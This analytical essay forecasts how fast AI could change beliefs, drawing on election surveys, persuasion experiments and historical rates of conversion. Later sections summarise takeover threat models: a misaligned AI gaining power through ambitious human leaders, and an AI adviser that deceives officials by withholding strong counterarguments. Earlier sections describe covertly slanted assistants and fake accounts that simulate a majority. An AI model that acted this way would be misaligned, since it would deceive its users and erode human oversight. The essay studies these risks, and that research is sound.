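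Surveys about the 2026 midterms produce very different results depending on the question. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project, a research group at Princeton, cites estimates that between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for election information. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of adults said they never used chatbots to learn about politics. In a survey described in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 62% of voters said they would rely on Google Search to learn about candidates. Many of them will have read AI-written text anyway, because Google often puts an AI summary above its results. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten adults read such summaries. People probably encounter AI on political subjects most widely through these summaries, but a few sentences of text are closer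 to a leaflet than to a 14-minute argument.

All of these figures measure exposure, and none of them shows how many votes AI changed.

### Assistants that lean one way

The first way AI could move a population faster is for an assistant's ordinary answers to favour one side, giving every user a small push. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. People noticed at once. Velez and colleagues tested a subtler instruction, which would be harder to spot.

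Their hidden persuasion moved people by about one point in eight weeks. If the assistants used by half of American adults all followed the same instruction, the national average would move by about half a point. That is probably an overestimate, because the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. The company could push on many issues at once, but outsiders could more easily detect the slant by asking the chatbot the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers. It would also need rival companies to cooperate. About a quarter of adults use Google's Gemini, the second most popular chatbot, and one in ten or fewer use Grok.

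An assistant could also lean one way by accident, as Altman worried, but so far there is better evidence that its answers lean towards the views of whoever is asking. In the last days before the midterms, the Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states put election questions to their own accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two other AI models rated the slant of each answer without being told whether memory was on. With memory on, the answers moved about 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. When asked for voting advice, the chatbot endorsed a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers, both with memory on. These results are preliminary and the slant is small. Such a slant would push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions and leave average opinion about where it was.

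*DeliberationBench* (2026) also found that talking with AI models did not make people's opinions converge. It compared 4,088 such conversations with earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens discussed the same policy questions with one another. The polls had narrowed the spread of opinion and the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The AI conversations slightly widened the spread and did not detectably change the gap. If the models had drawn everyone towards the same answer, the gap should have narrowed.

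### Simulated majorities

AI accounts could also make a rare belief look common. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 members of an online forum hold a belief. To make it look as if half of them do, someone would need 60 false accounts for every 100 real ones. But if only 10 of the 100 members post, and two of those hold the belief, six false accounts are enough to make half of the visible members appear to hold it. The false accounts would keep stating the belief whatever others said, and in models of conformity a minority that never changes its position has far more influence than its size suggests.

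Using AI accounts to make a view look popular may also work better on social media than in most of everyday life. The experiments that most clearly found conformity showed people an exact count of others' choices on a screen, much like the number of likes on a post. However, Facebook's 2010 reminder to vote worked only when it showed friends' faces, and while AI accounts can easily pose as strangers, it is much harder for them to pose as someone's friends.

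*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tested a small version of this by showing people one AI agent trying to persuade another. People rated the persuader as more persuasive when the second agent gave in than when it held out, but neither rating differed significantly from the control. The experiment measured how persuasive the agent seemed, which Chen and colleagues point out rarely predicts whether a message changes minds.

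Companies that investigated covert campaigns run with AI found that these also have trouble attracting an audience. Accounts that join existing discussions instead of publishing their own posts may have less trouble. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

### A source people defer to

If people come to treat AI as an authority, which anthropologists would call prestige bias, an exposure could change their beliefs without a long argument or 37 factual claims. Their trust could also increase both the immediate effect and how much of it lasts.

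Some voters already defer in this way. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Jeremiah Hain, a psychotherapist in Los Angeles who used ChatGPT to choose candidates for mayor and other offices because he had no time for his usual research. "I actually respect its intelligence, I guess," he said. Most people are warier. In the Verasight poll, 63% of adults were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help choose a candidate in the midterms. In a poll reported by Fortune (2024), only 8% of Americans thought chatbots' answers were always or often factual.

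Deference may grow with use. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for a month as they discussed possible misinformation with an AI. Their agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% at the start to 28.5% in the fourth week, while signs of independent thinking stayed at about 7%. This may be a sensible response to an AI that was usually right, but it would still leave people more exposed if the AI later became unreliable or dishonest. On Velez and colleagues' platform, average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 in a month of ordinary use. The hidden persuasion seemed to work better on people who trusted the chatbot, but the difference could be due to chance.

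Chatbots' answers do not always deserve that trust. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots gave voters wrong information about voting and recommended candidates. The newsletter Anchor Change, whose writer advises the testing company Forum AI, reports that about 90% of the answers it evaluated on the midterms had a factual error, a partisan lean, a foreign state-controlled source or a combination of these.

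Deference probably matters most in contests that voters know little about, such as local offices and ballot measures. Between 8% and 40% of adults had used AI for election information. If the same share of voters consulted a chatbot about a local race, and its answer changed the choice of one in ten of them, the result would move by 0.8 to 4 percentage points. That is enough to decide many elections, but the chatbot would have to give all of them the same answer, and in the Princeton test ChatGPT almost never told people whom to choose.

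### Rival AIs and inattention

Opposing persuaders can cancel out much of what AI achieves. If one side reaches 10% of the population and the other reaches 8% with an equally good model, the lasting shift falls from 0.19 points to 0.04. The experiments on candidates and conspiracy theories suggest that AI can argue either side of many questions with similar success, so a side without an advantage in truth or reach shouldn't expect to gain much. But those experiments measured each side separately, and a person who hears both may remember the better argument, believe whichever came last or stop listening.

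*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) simulated such a contest in networks of 18 to 42 AI agents that posted and read one another's messages. With a single persuader, 53% of the agents running on GPT-4o switched to the persuader's side and were still there at the end. When a rival argued the opposite, opinions mostly settled near the position the underlying model had held before the simulation. AI agents are a poor guide to people, whose starting opinions do not come from one company's training. Still, the result suggests that if campaigns on both sides use the same few models and cancel each other out, any lean in those models would matter more.

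A monopoly would remove this brake, as it did when the Nazis took over German radio in 1933. There would be little organised opposition to a government that allowed only approved chatbots, or to a single assistant that almost everyone used.

Inattention is harder to overcome, because it doesn't depend on opponents responding. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it touches on work, money and the economy, which people often discuss. Other political subjects would have given the chatbot fewer opportunities to raise them, since only 0.04% of conversations on their platform concerned abortion, 0.3% immigration and 0.7% the war in Iran.

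Even so, after five weeks the chatbot had brought up basic income with only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. The share rose to 60% by the end. They estimate that reaching as many people without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks. A chatbot that pushed harder would reach people sooner but also annoy them. When the researchers replayed some of the conversations with an instruction to persuade openly, a model trained to predict users' preferences rated the replies markedly lower.

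Attention to politics varies, however. The primaries raised the political share of Claude conversations only from about 0.4% to 0.5%, but an invasion or a banking collapse could lead much of a country to ask AI assistants about the same thing in the same week. Finnish opinion on NATO jumped in such a week. An assistant that leaned one way then would reach far more people on a single question than Velez and colleagues' chatbot did in eight weeks, and it would reach many of them before they had settled on an answer.

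## What history can and cannot say about AI forecasts

The logistic rate r ranges from about 0.02 a year for Iran's conversion to Islam to about 40 a year for the crowds in Leipzig. By picking a single case from that range, a forecaster can make almost any forecast look ordinary or absurd. The slow and fast rates mostly measure different things, so a forecaster has to know what each one measures before using it.

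### The cases side by side

The table runs roughly from slowest to fastest. The third column gives the time a belief would take to go from 10% to 90% of a population at the rate in its row, even for movements that never came near 10%.

| Case | r per year | 10% to 90% | What the rate measures | Main drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam in Iran, 750–950 | 0.019 | 230 years | Families that ever converted | Taxes, jobs, social ties |
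| Christianity in sub-Saharan Africa, 1900–2020 | at least 0.023 | at most 194 years | Estimated and self-reported affiliation | Mission schools, trade, migration |
| Latter-day Saints, 1950–1980 | 0.028 | 157 years | Names on church rolls | Friends, relatives, births |
| Christianity in the Roman Empire, 40–300 | 0.034 | 130 years | Historians' estimates of believers | Friends, households, births |
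| Evangelicals in Brazil, 1991–2010 | 0.055 | 80 years | Census answers | Neighbours, relatives, broadcasts |
| Americans with no religion, 2007–2014 | 0.063 | 70 years | Survey answers | Younger generations, people leaving churches |
| Support for same-sex marriage, US, 1996–2021 | 0.073 | 60 years | Survey answers | Changes of mind, younger generations |
| Approval of interracial marriage, US, 1958–2021 | 0.094 | 47 years | Survey answers | Probably much the same |
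| Christianity in a typical Austronesian society | 0.15–0.23 | 19–29 years | Converts, mostly in small populations | Chiefs, missions |
| Latter-day Saints, 1830–1850 | 0.26 | 17 years | Members of a tiny church | Ready-made congregations, British poverty |
| Reformation in German cities, 1523–1530 | 0.34–0.55 | 8–13 years | Official religion of towns | Councils, preachers, printing |
| Hybrid corn in Iowa | 0.36, then 1.0 | 12, then 4 years | Farmers planting it | Profit, copying neighbours |
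| Nazi Party, 1928–1932 | 0.74 | 6 years | Votes | Depression, collapse of rival parties |
| Soka Gakkai, 1951–1957 | 0.8 | 5 years | Households the movement claimed | Uprooted city migrants, pressure from friends |
| Bolshevik Party, 1917 | 3.2–4.2 | 13–16 months | Party members | Collapse of the state |
| Nazi Party, early 1933 | 4.5 | 1 year | Party members | Careers under a new government |
| NATO membership in Finland, early 2022 | 7 | 8 months | Survey answers | Russia's invasion of Ukraine |
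| Protest in Leipzig, autumn 1989 | 40 | 6 weeks | People marching | Falling fear of the police |

When large populations changed their religion or moral views, r was between about 0.02 and 0.1 over any period longer than ten years. The faster rows measure other things, such as conversions on small islands, town council decisions, votes, party membership or attendance at a march.

Even the slow rates overstate persuasion, because they include births. Stark thought that Christian families also benefited from a surplus of women. University of Washington Magazine's *UW professor hailed for his ‘masterpiece of historical sociology’* gives his figure of 131 men for every 100 women in pagan Rome, a ratio that changed among Christians because they rejected abortion and infanticide. If births supplied 40% of Christian growth, conversion accounted for an r of only about 0.02.

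### Reading a forecast against the table

A forecast needs a starting share, a final share and a number of years. The required rate is the difference between the two logits divided by the years. Going from 10% to 50% in two years takes

r = (0 + 2.197) / 2 = 1.10

which is 33 times the rate of early Christianity and 1.5 times that of the Nazi vote. Small changes in the wording of a forecast matter a great deal.

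| Forecast | r needed | Nearest historical case |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 50% in ten years | 0.041 | Christianity in the Roman Empire |
| 40% to 50% in two years | 0.20 | Missions on Pacific islands |
| 10% to 50% in five years | 0.44 | German towns adopting the Reformation |
| 10% to 50% in two years | 1.10 | Hybrid corn, once a fifth of farmers had it |
| 1% to 50% in two years | 2.30 | Slower only than party membership in 1917 and 1933, Finland and Leipzig |

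None of these rates is impossible, since Finnish opinion moved at six times the 1.10 rate. But the Finns changed their answer to a practical question after a neighbour started a war. Their case is the wrong comparison for a forecast that a new faith will grow from a tenth of a country's people to half in two years, and no case in the table comes close to that rate in a population of that size.

### The movements nobody remembers

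Except for the last few years of some series, every row in the table describes a success, and successes are a small minority. In *The Basis of Mormon Success*, Stark (1998) says he began developing a theory of why religions succeed because almost every published study of a new religion described one that had failed or soon would. He guessed elsewhere that no more than one new religious movement in a thousand attracts 100,000 followers and lasts a century. David Barrett, who edited the *World Christian Encyclopedia*, estimated in about 2001 that two or three new religions appeared every day. These guesses imply that about one of the religions founded each year will ever reach 100,000 followers, which is 0.03% of the present population of the United States.

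Soka Gakkai was one of the few new religions in postwar Japan that went on to claim millions of members. So many sprang up that scholars had to separate the "new religions" from the "new new religions", according to an article on the religious news site WWRN, and one Western writer called the period "the rush hour of the gods". The Nazis also had many rivals. In 1920 Germany had about 70 small nationalist and antisemitic groups. Nearly all are now forgotten, though they shared most of the Nazis' grievances and lived through the same crises.

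The one-in-a-thousand figure applies to movements that start from nothing. Most of them fail before they reach a tenth of the population, and nobody seems to have counted how many of those that get that far go on to win a majority. The modern cases suggest that stalling is common. Growth slowed among Brazil's evangelicals, Americans with no religion and Soka Gakkai before any of them reached 30%.

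Extrapolation can also work for years before it fails. Christianity Today's *Saints Rising* reports that when Stark checked his projections for the Latter-day Saints in 1996, the church had a million more members than his highest projection. He stood by his forecast of 265 million members by 2080. That forecast implies about 28 million members in 2024, but the church reported 17.5 million. In *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*, Stark called his growth curve for early Christianity "a very small achievement" and considered his theory of why religions succeed more important. He was right as far as forecasting is concerned, because a curve fitted to a movement that succeeded cannot show which movement will succeed next.

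### What the fast cases had in common

Apart from hybrid corn, which was profitable for the farmers who switched, every case with an r above about 0.2 involved a crisis, the backing of people in power, or an audience that already partly agreed. Several involved more than one.

The early growth of the Latter-day Saints shows how much the audience matters. Six men founded the church in April 1830, and it had 280 members by the end of the year, largely because a preacher named Sidney Rigdon converted and brought more than a hundred of his congregation with him. In the 1840s membership tripled to 51,839. Without British converts, it would have fallen from 12,948 to 11,655. The missionaries preached much the same message on both sides of the Atlantic, but in Britain they met people whom enclosure had driven off the land and into industrial slums, and the church chartered ships to take converts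 to America.

Stark argues that people prefer a religion that lets them keep what they have already learned. A Christian who joins the Latter-day Saints keeps the Bible and adds the Book of Mormon, while one who joins the Hare Krishnas has to learn different scriptures. By this argument, an AI would have more success persuading people of a variation on what they already believe than of something wholly new.

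These conditions are closer to necessary than sufficient. The Depression hit the United States about as hard as it hit Germany but did not produce a mass fascist party there, and Russia's wars of 2008 and 2014 did not lastingly change Finnish opinion on NATO. A forecaster who expects a crisis still has to ask how often such crises change the belief in question.

AI might also cause the kind of crisis in which beliefs change quickly. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay from an online forum, suggests that mass unemployment caused by AI could unsettle people as badly as the upheavals of the early twentieth century did. If so, a forecast of fast belief change during rapid AI progress could come true even if no AI persuaded anyone.

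### Whether the best human persuaders mark a limit

Forecasts of faster change than the table records depend on AI persuading better than any person has. In an online exchange with Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubted that this was possible. The blogger could imagine an AI as good at founding cults as L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but not a "super-Hubbard" who could win over people with no inclination to join a cult.

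Alexander replied that the most extreme case on record is not evidence of a limit. Socrates, he said, might have decided that nothing gets colder than about 40°F, because Athens seldom does, but scientists found the real minimum only through careful experiment and theory. He added that Hubbard was a poor choice of maximum, since people stop calling a movement a cult once it gets big enough. He put Hitler a level above Hubbard and Muhammad a level above Hitler, and said the level to worry about was the one above Muhammad.

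Hubbard was clearly not the limit of human persuasion, since Scientology had perhaps 100,000 members at its peak and the Nazis had nine times that before they took office. But Hitler is a weaker example of irresistible persuasion than Alexander suggests. He led the party throughout, yet its r was −0.04 from 1924 to 1928, 0.92 over the next two years and −0.69 in the autumn of 1932. Several German states banned him from speaking for part of the first period, which may explain some of the stagnation, but Bavaria lifted its ban more than a year before the party's poor result in 1928.

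Selb and Munzert (2018) found in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* that Hitler's speeches won few votes. He made 455 public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, before a total audience of at least 4.5 million, yet most of the estimated effects were within one percentage point of zero. The estimate was negative for the period between 1930 and July 1932, when the Nazi Party made its largest gain. The one exception was the presidential run-off of April 1932, when the government had limited the campaign to six days and Hitler flew to 21 events while President Hindenburg did not campaign.

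Comparing the counties Hitler visited with similar ones would miss any effect that spread evenly across the country, though Selb and Munzert think such an effect unlikely because the Nazis had little access to the national press and radio. The comparison also tests only the effect of his visits, and can't measure how much it mattered that he chose the party's message, held its factions together and wanted power more than his rivals did.

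Alexander also cites estimates that 90% of Germans approved of Hitler during the war. Germans had good reason to hide their disapproval, but the list experiment on Vladimir Putin suggests that much of this kind of support can be sincere. Muhammad's case involves both persuasion and conquest. Many Arabian tribes withdrew their allegiance when he died, and his successor fought to bring them back. Muhammad's followers soon conquered Iran, but a century later only about 8% of the Iranian families that would eventually convert had done so.

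Alexander's examples are therefore better evidence of what an exceptional leader can do with an opportunity than of how many minds one person can change by talking. His logical point still holds, and experiments have since supported it for one kind of persuasion. In his newsletter *Import AI 462*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) calls the results of Hackenburg and colleagues "definitive" evidence that AI now beats humans at persuading by text. But the coached debaters matched the AI when it had to write at human speed and length, so its advantage came from the quantity of text, and readers can take in only a limited amount.

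Others expect larger gains. A persuader who fails with most people may be extremely persuasive to a few, and an AI could in principle be the right persuader for each person, or rehearse a conversation many times on simulated listeners before having it. But feedback on persuasion is noisy and much slower than in chess, where a program learns at once whether it has won. It takes months to find out whether a conversation has changed someone's life. The model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to pick persuasive replies learned only from opinion ratings at the end of a chat.

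The blog post *levels of superpersuasion* ranks possible AI abilities, from being less convincing than a decent salesman to controlling a person's every movement. It puts the likely ceiling at a charismatic leader who can speak to very many people at once, perhaps with a different approach for each. It argues that tailoring beyond about a hundred types of person probably wouldn't add much, which fits the British experiments, where personal details added 0.4 points. It also points out that human persuaders have advantages an AI wouldn't automatically get. They usually offer something in return, such as money, status or friendship, and famous leaders had a poster on every street corner.

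The historical range of belief change is a fairly good guide to what will happen under similar conditions, but a bad guide to the limits of what is possible. It should therefore carry a lot of weight in forecasts for the next few years with AI systems like today's, and much less in forecasts about systems far more capable than any person.

### Influence without mass conversion

Many people who worry about AI persuasion expect it to sway the people who make decisions, not whole populations, and a small r does little to rule that out. The Bolsheviks, for example, took over Russia with fewer than three members for every thousand people.

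*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes how an AI that wanted power could work through human leaders. It would help many ambitious people at once and then concentrate on those who made progress. This turns the rarity of success from an obstacle into a matter of numbers. If each candidate had a 1% chance, the probability that at least one of 70 succeeded would be

1 − 0.99^70 = 0.505

or about even. That calculation is too favourable, because the candidates would compete with one another for the same office and depend on the same crisis. The essay reports the opposing view that power works like an efficient market, in which other people notice a new method and respond to it. It replies that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opening, and that an AI could wait too.

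The essay also considers changing mass beliefs through children, because adults' existing beliefs resist replacement. This would be slow, since generational replacement alone takes at least 60 years or so to spread a belief from 10% to 90% of adults.

Forecasts that AI will help a small group seize a state should start from the record of coups and revolutions rather than from Stark's curve. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. Coups succeed far more often than new religions do, and they take only days. But the coup success rate overstates a plot's chances, because the count leaves out plots that the authorities stopped early.

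The historical rates become relevant again after such a group takes power. Emperors and caliphs controlled whole states, and their subjects still took generations to convert. If an AI won over a government, the table suggests that party membership and publicly professed beliefs could change within a year, while religion and moral views would take much longer.

In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, the danger comes from an adviser that people have good reason to trust. The essay describes a hypothetical politician whose AI has been right many times and now reports that a longtime aide is disloyal. The chief of staff, who has used the same AI, agrees, and so does a think tank whose report the AI helped write. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI gives the weakest arguments available. The politician dismisses the aide,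 although nobody's religion or politics has changed.

The essay answers three objections. First, governments may adopt AI slowly, but the American defence secretary announced in January 2026 that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's networks. Second, people resist beliefs that it does not suit them to hold, but trusting an adviser that is usually right lets an official work faster than rivals who check everything. Third, the truth may come out, but tobacco executives maintained for years that smoking was safe while others tried to correct them. The essay's best hope is that a rival AI might expose the lie, though that AI would need a motive and access to the same official.

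One reader objected that this is a problem of deference rather than persuasion, and that democracies have survived many human experts with agendas of their own. The author replied that a human expert could seldom mislead many decision-makers at once, whereas one AI could advise all of them. This difference seems more important. Many advisers have misled rulers, though nobody has counted how often, and none served most of a government at the same time. Rasputin famously influenced Russia's last Tsar, but he advised only one royal family, and his enemies were able to kill him. The table provides almost no evidence about how often an AI adviser might mislead a government.

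### From the historical range to an estimate

A forecaster predicting mass belief can start by stating exactly what will change. Suppose the claim is that the share of American adults who hold a moral belief, as measured by the same poll question, will rise from 10% to 50% in two years. The required r is 1.10, and the comparable cases are the American survey series on same-sex marriage, interracial marriage and religion.

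Those three series cover about 130 years between them, or 66 periods of two years, and none contains a change that fast. A standard rule for events that have never happened, due to Laplace, adds one success and one failure to the record, which gives

1 / (66 + 2) = 1.5%

This estimate is a rough starting point. The series are famous because opinion moved so far, so the estimate is too high. It is also less certain than an estimate from 66 independent trials would be, because periods within the same series resemble each other.

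The next adjustment is for the chance of a shock. A forecaster might think there is a 5% chance of an event in the next two years that bears on the belief as directly as the invasion of Ukraine bore on NATO membership. One of Russia's three wars since 2008 permanently changed Finnish opinion on joining NATO, so the forecaster would multiply 5% by one third and add about 1.7 points to the probability. The addition would probably be smaller for a moral belief than for a question of security.

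To raise a belief from 10% to 50% of adults, AI would have to convert 44% of everyone who does not yet hold it. The open conversation that Velez and colleagues tested immediately shifted 21 people in 100. If the effects did not fade and every conversation worked as well as the first, reaching 50% would take three conversations with each unconvinced adult. If only 14% of each effect lasted, as in the British follow-up, it would take about 20, all on the same side and with nobody arguing back. Elections and voting make up about half a percent of Americans' conversations with Claude, so ordinary use would not produce anything like this.

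A forecaster could still give some weight to much stronger systems. If there is a 10% chance that such systems arrive and most adults discuss the belief with them, and a 20% chance that this is enough, the forecast rises by two percentage points to about 5%. Both probabilities are guesses, and someone who expects superhuman AI by 2028 could reasonably choose larger ones. Stating them separately at least shows where two forecasters disagree.

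More modest forecasts depend much more on what AI can do now. The earlier estimates assume that a tenth of the population talks to an AI every month for a year. For a belief that already has 40% support, they give an r between 0.01 and 0.27, if average agreement moves in step with the share who agree. Going from 40% to 50% in two years requires an r of 0.20. AI persuasion alone would be enough only under the estimate that assumes the twelfth conversation works as well as the first, although a belief that was already rising as fast as support for same-sex marriage would need less help.

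Several developments should raise these estimates. The most informative would be a trial that randomly assigned people to one, four or twelve openly persuasive conversations and found that the effects added up and lasted at least a year. Evidence that AI could change people's religion or party, rather than their view of a policy they had hardly considered, would matter nearly as much. So would a jump in the effect of a single conversation, which has barely grown since early 2025, or a government allowing only one AI assistant. The estimates should fall if repeated conversations turn out to add little, or if people learn to discount AI as they discount a partisan newspaper.

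Within a year, polls can test a forecast that a belief will spread fast. A belief that starts at 10% and grows at r = 1.10 a year should reach 25% after twelve months. Two polls of 1,000 people a year apart measure r to within about 0.29 when support is near 10%, so a result below 20% would be hard to reconcile with the forecast unless its author had predicted a slow start. If the belief is growing that fast, comparing frequent users of AI with similar people who rarely use it would help to show whether AI is the cause.
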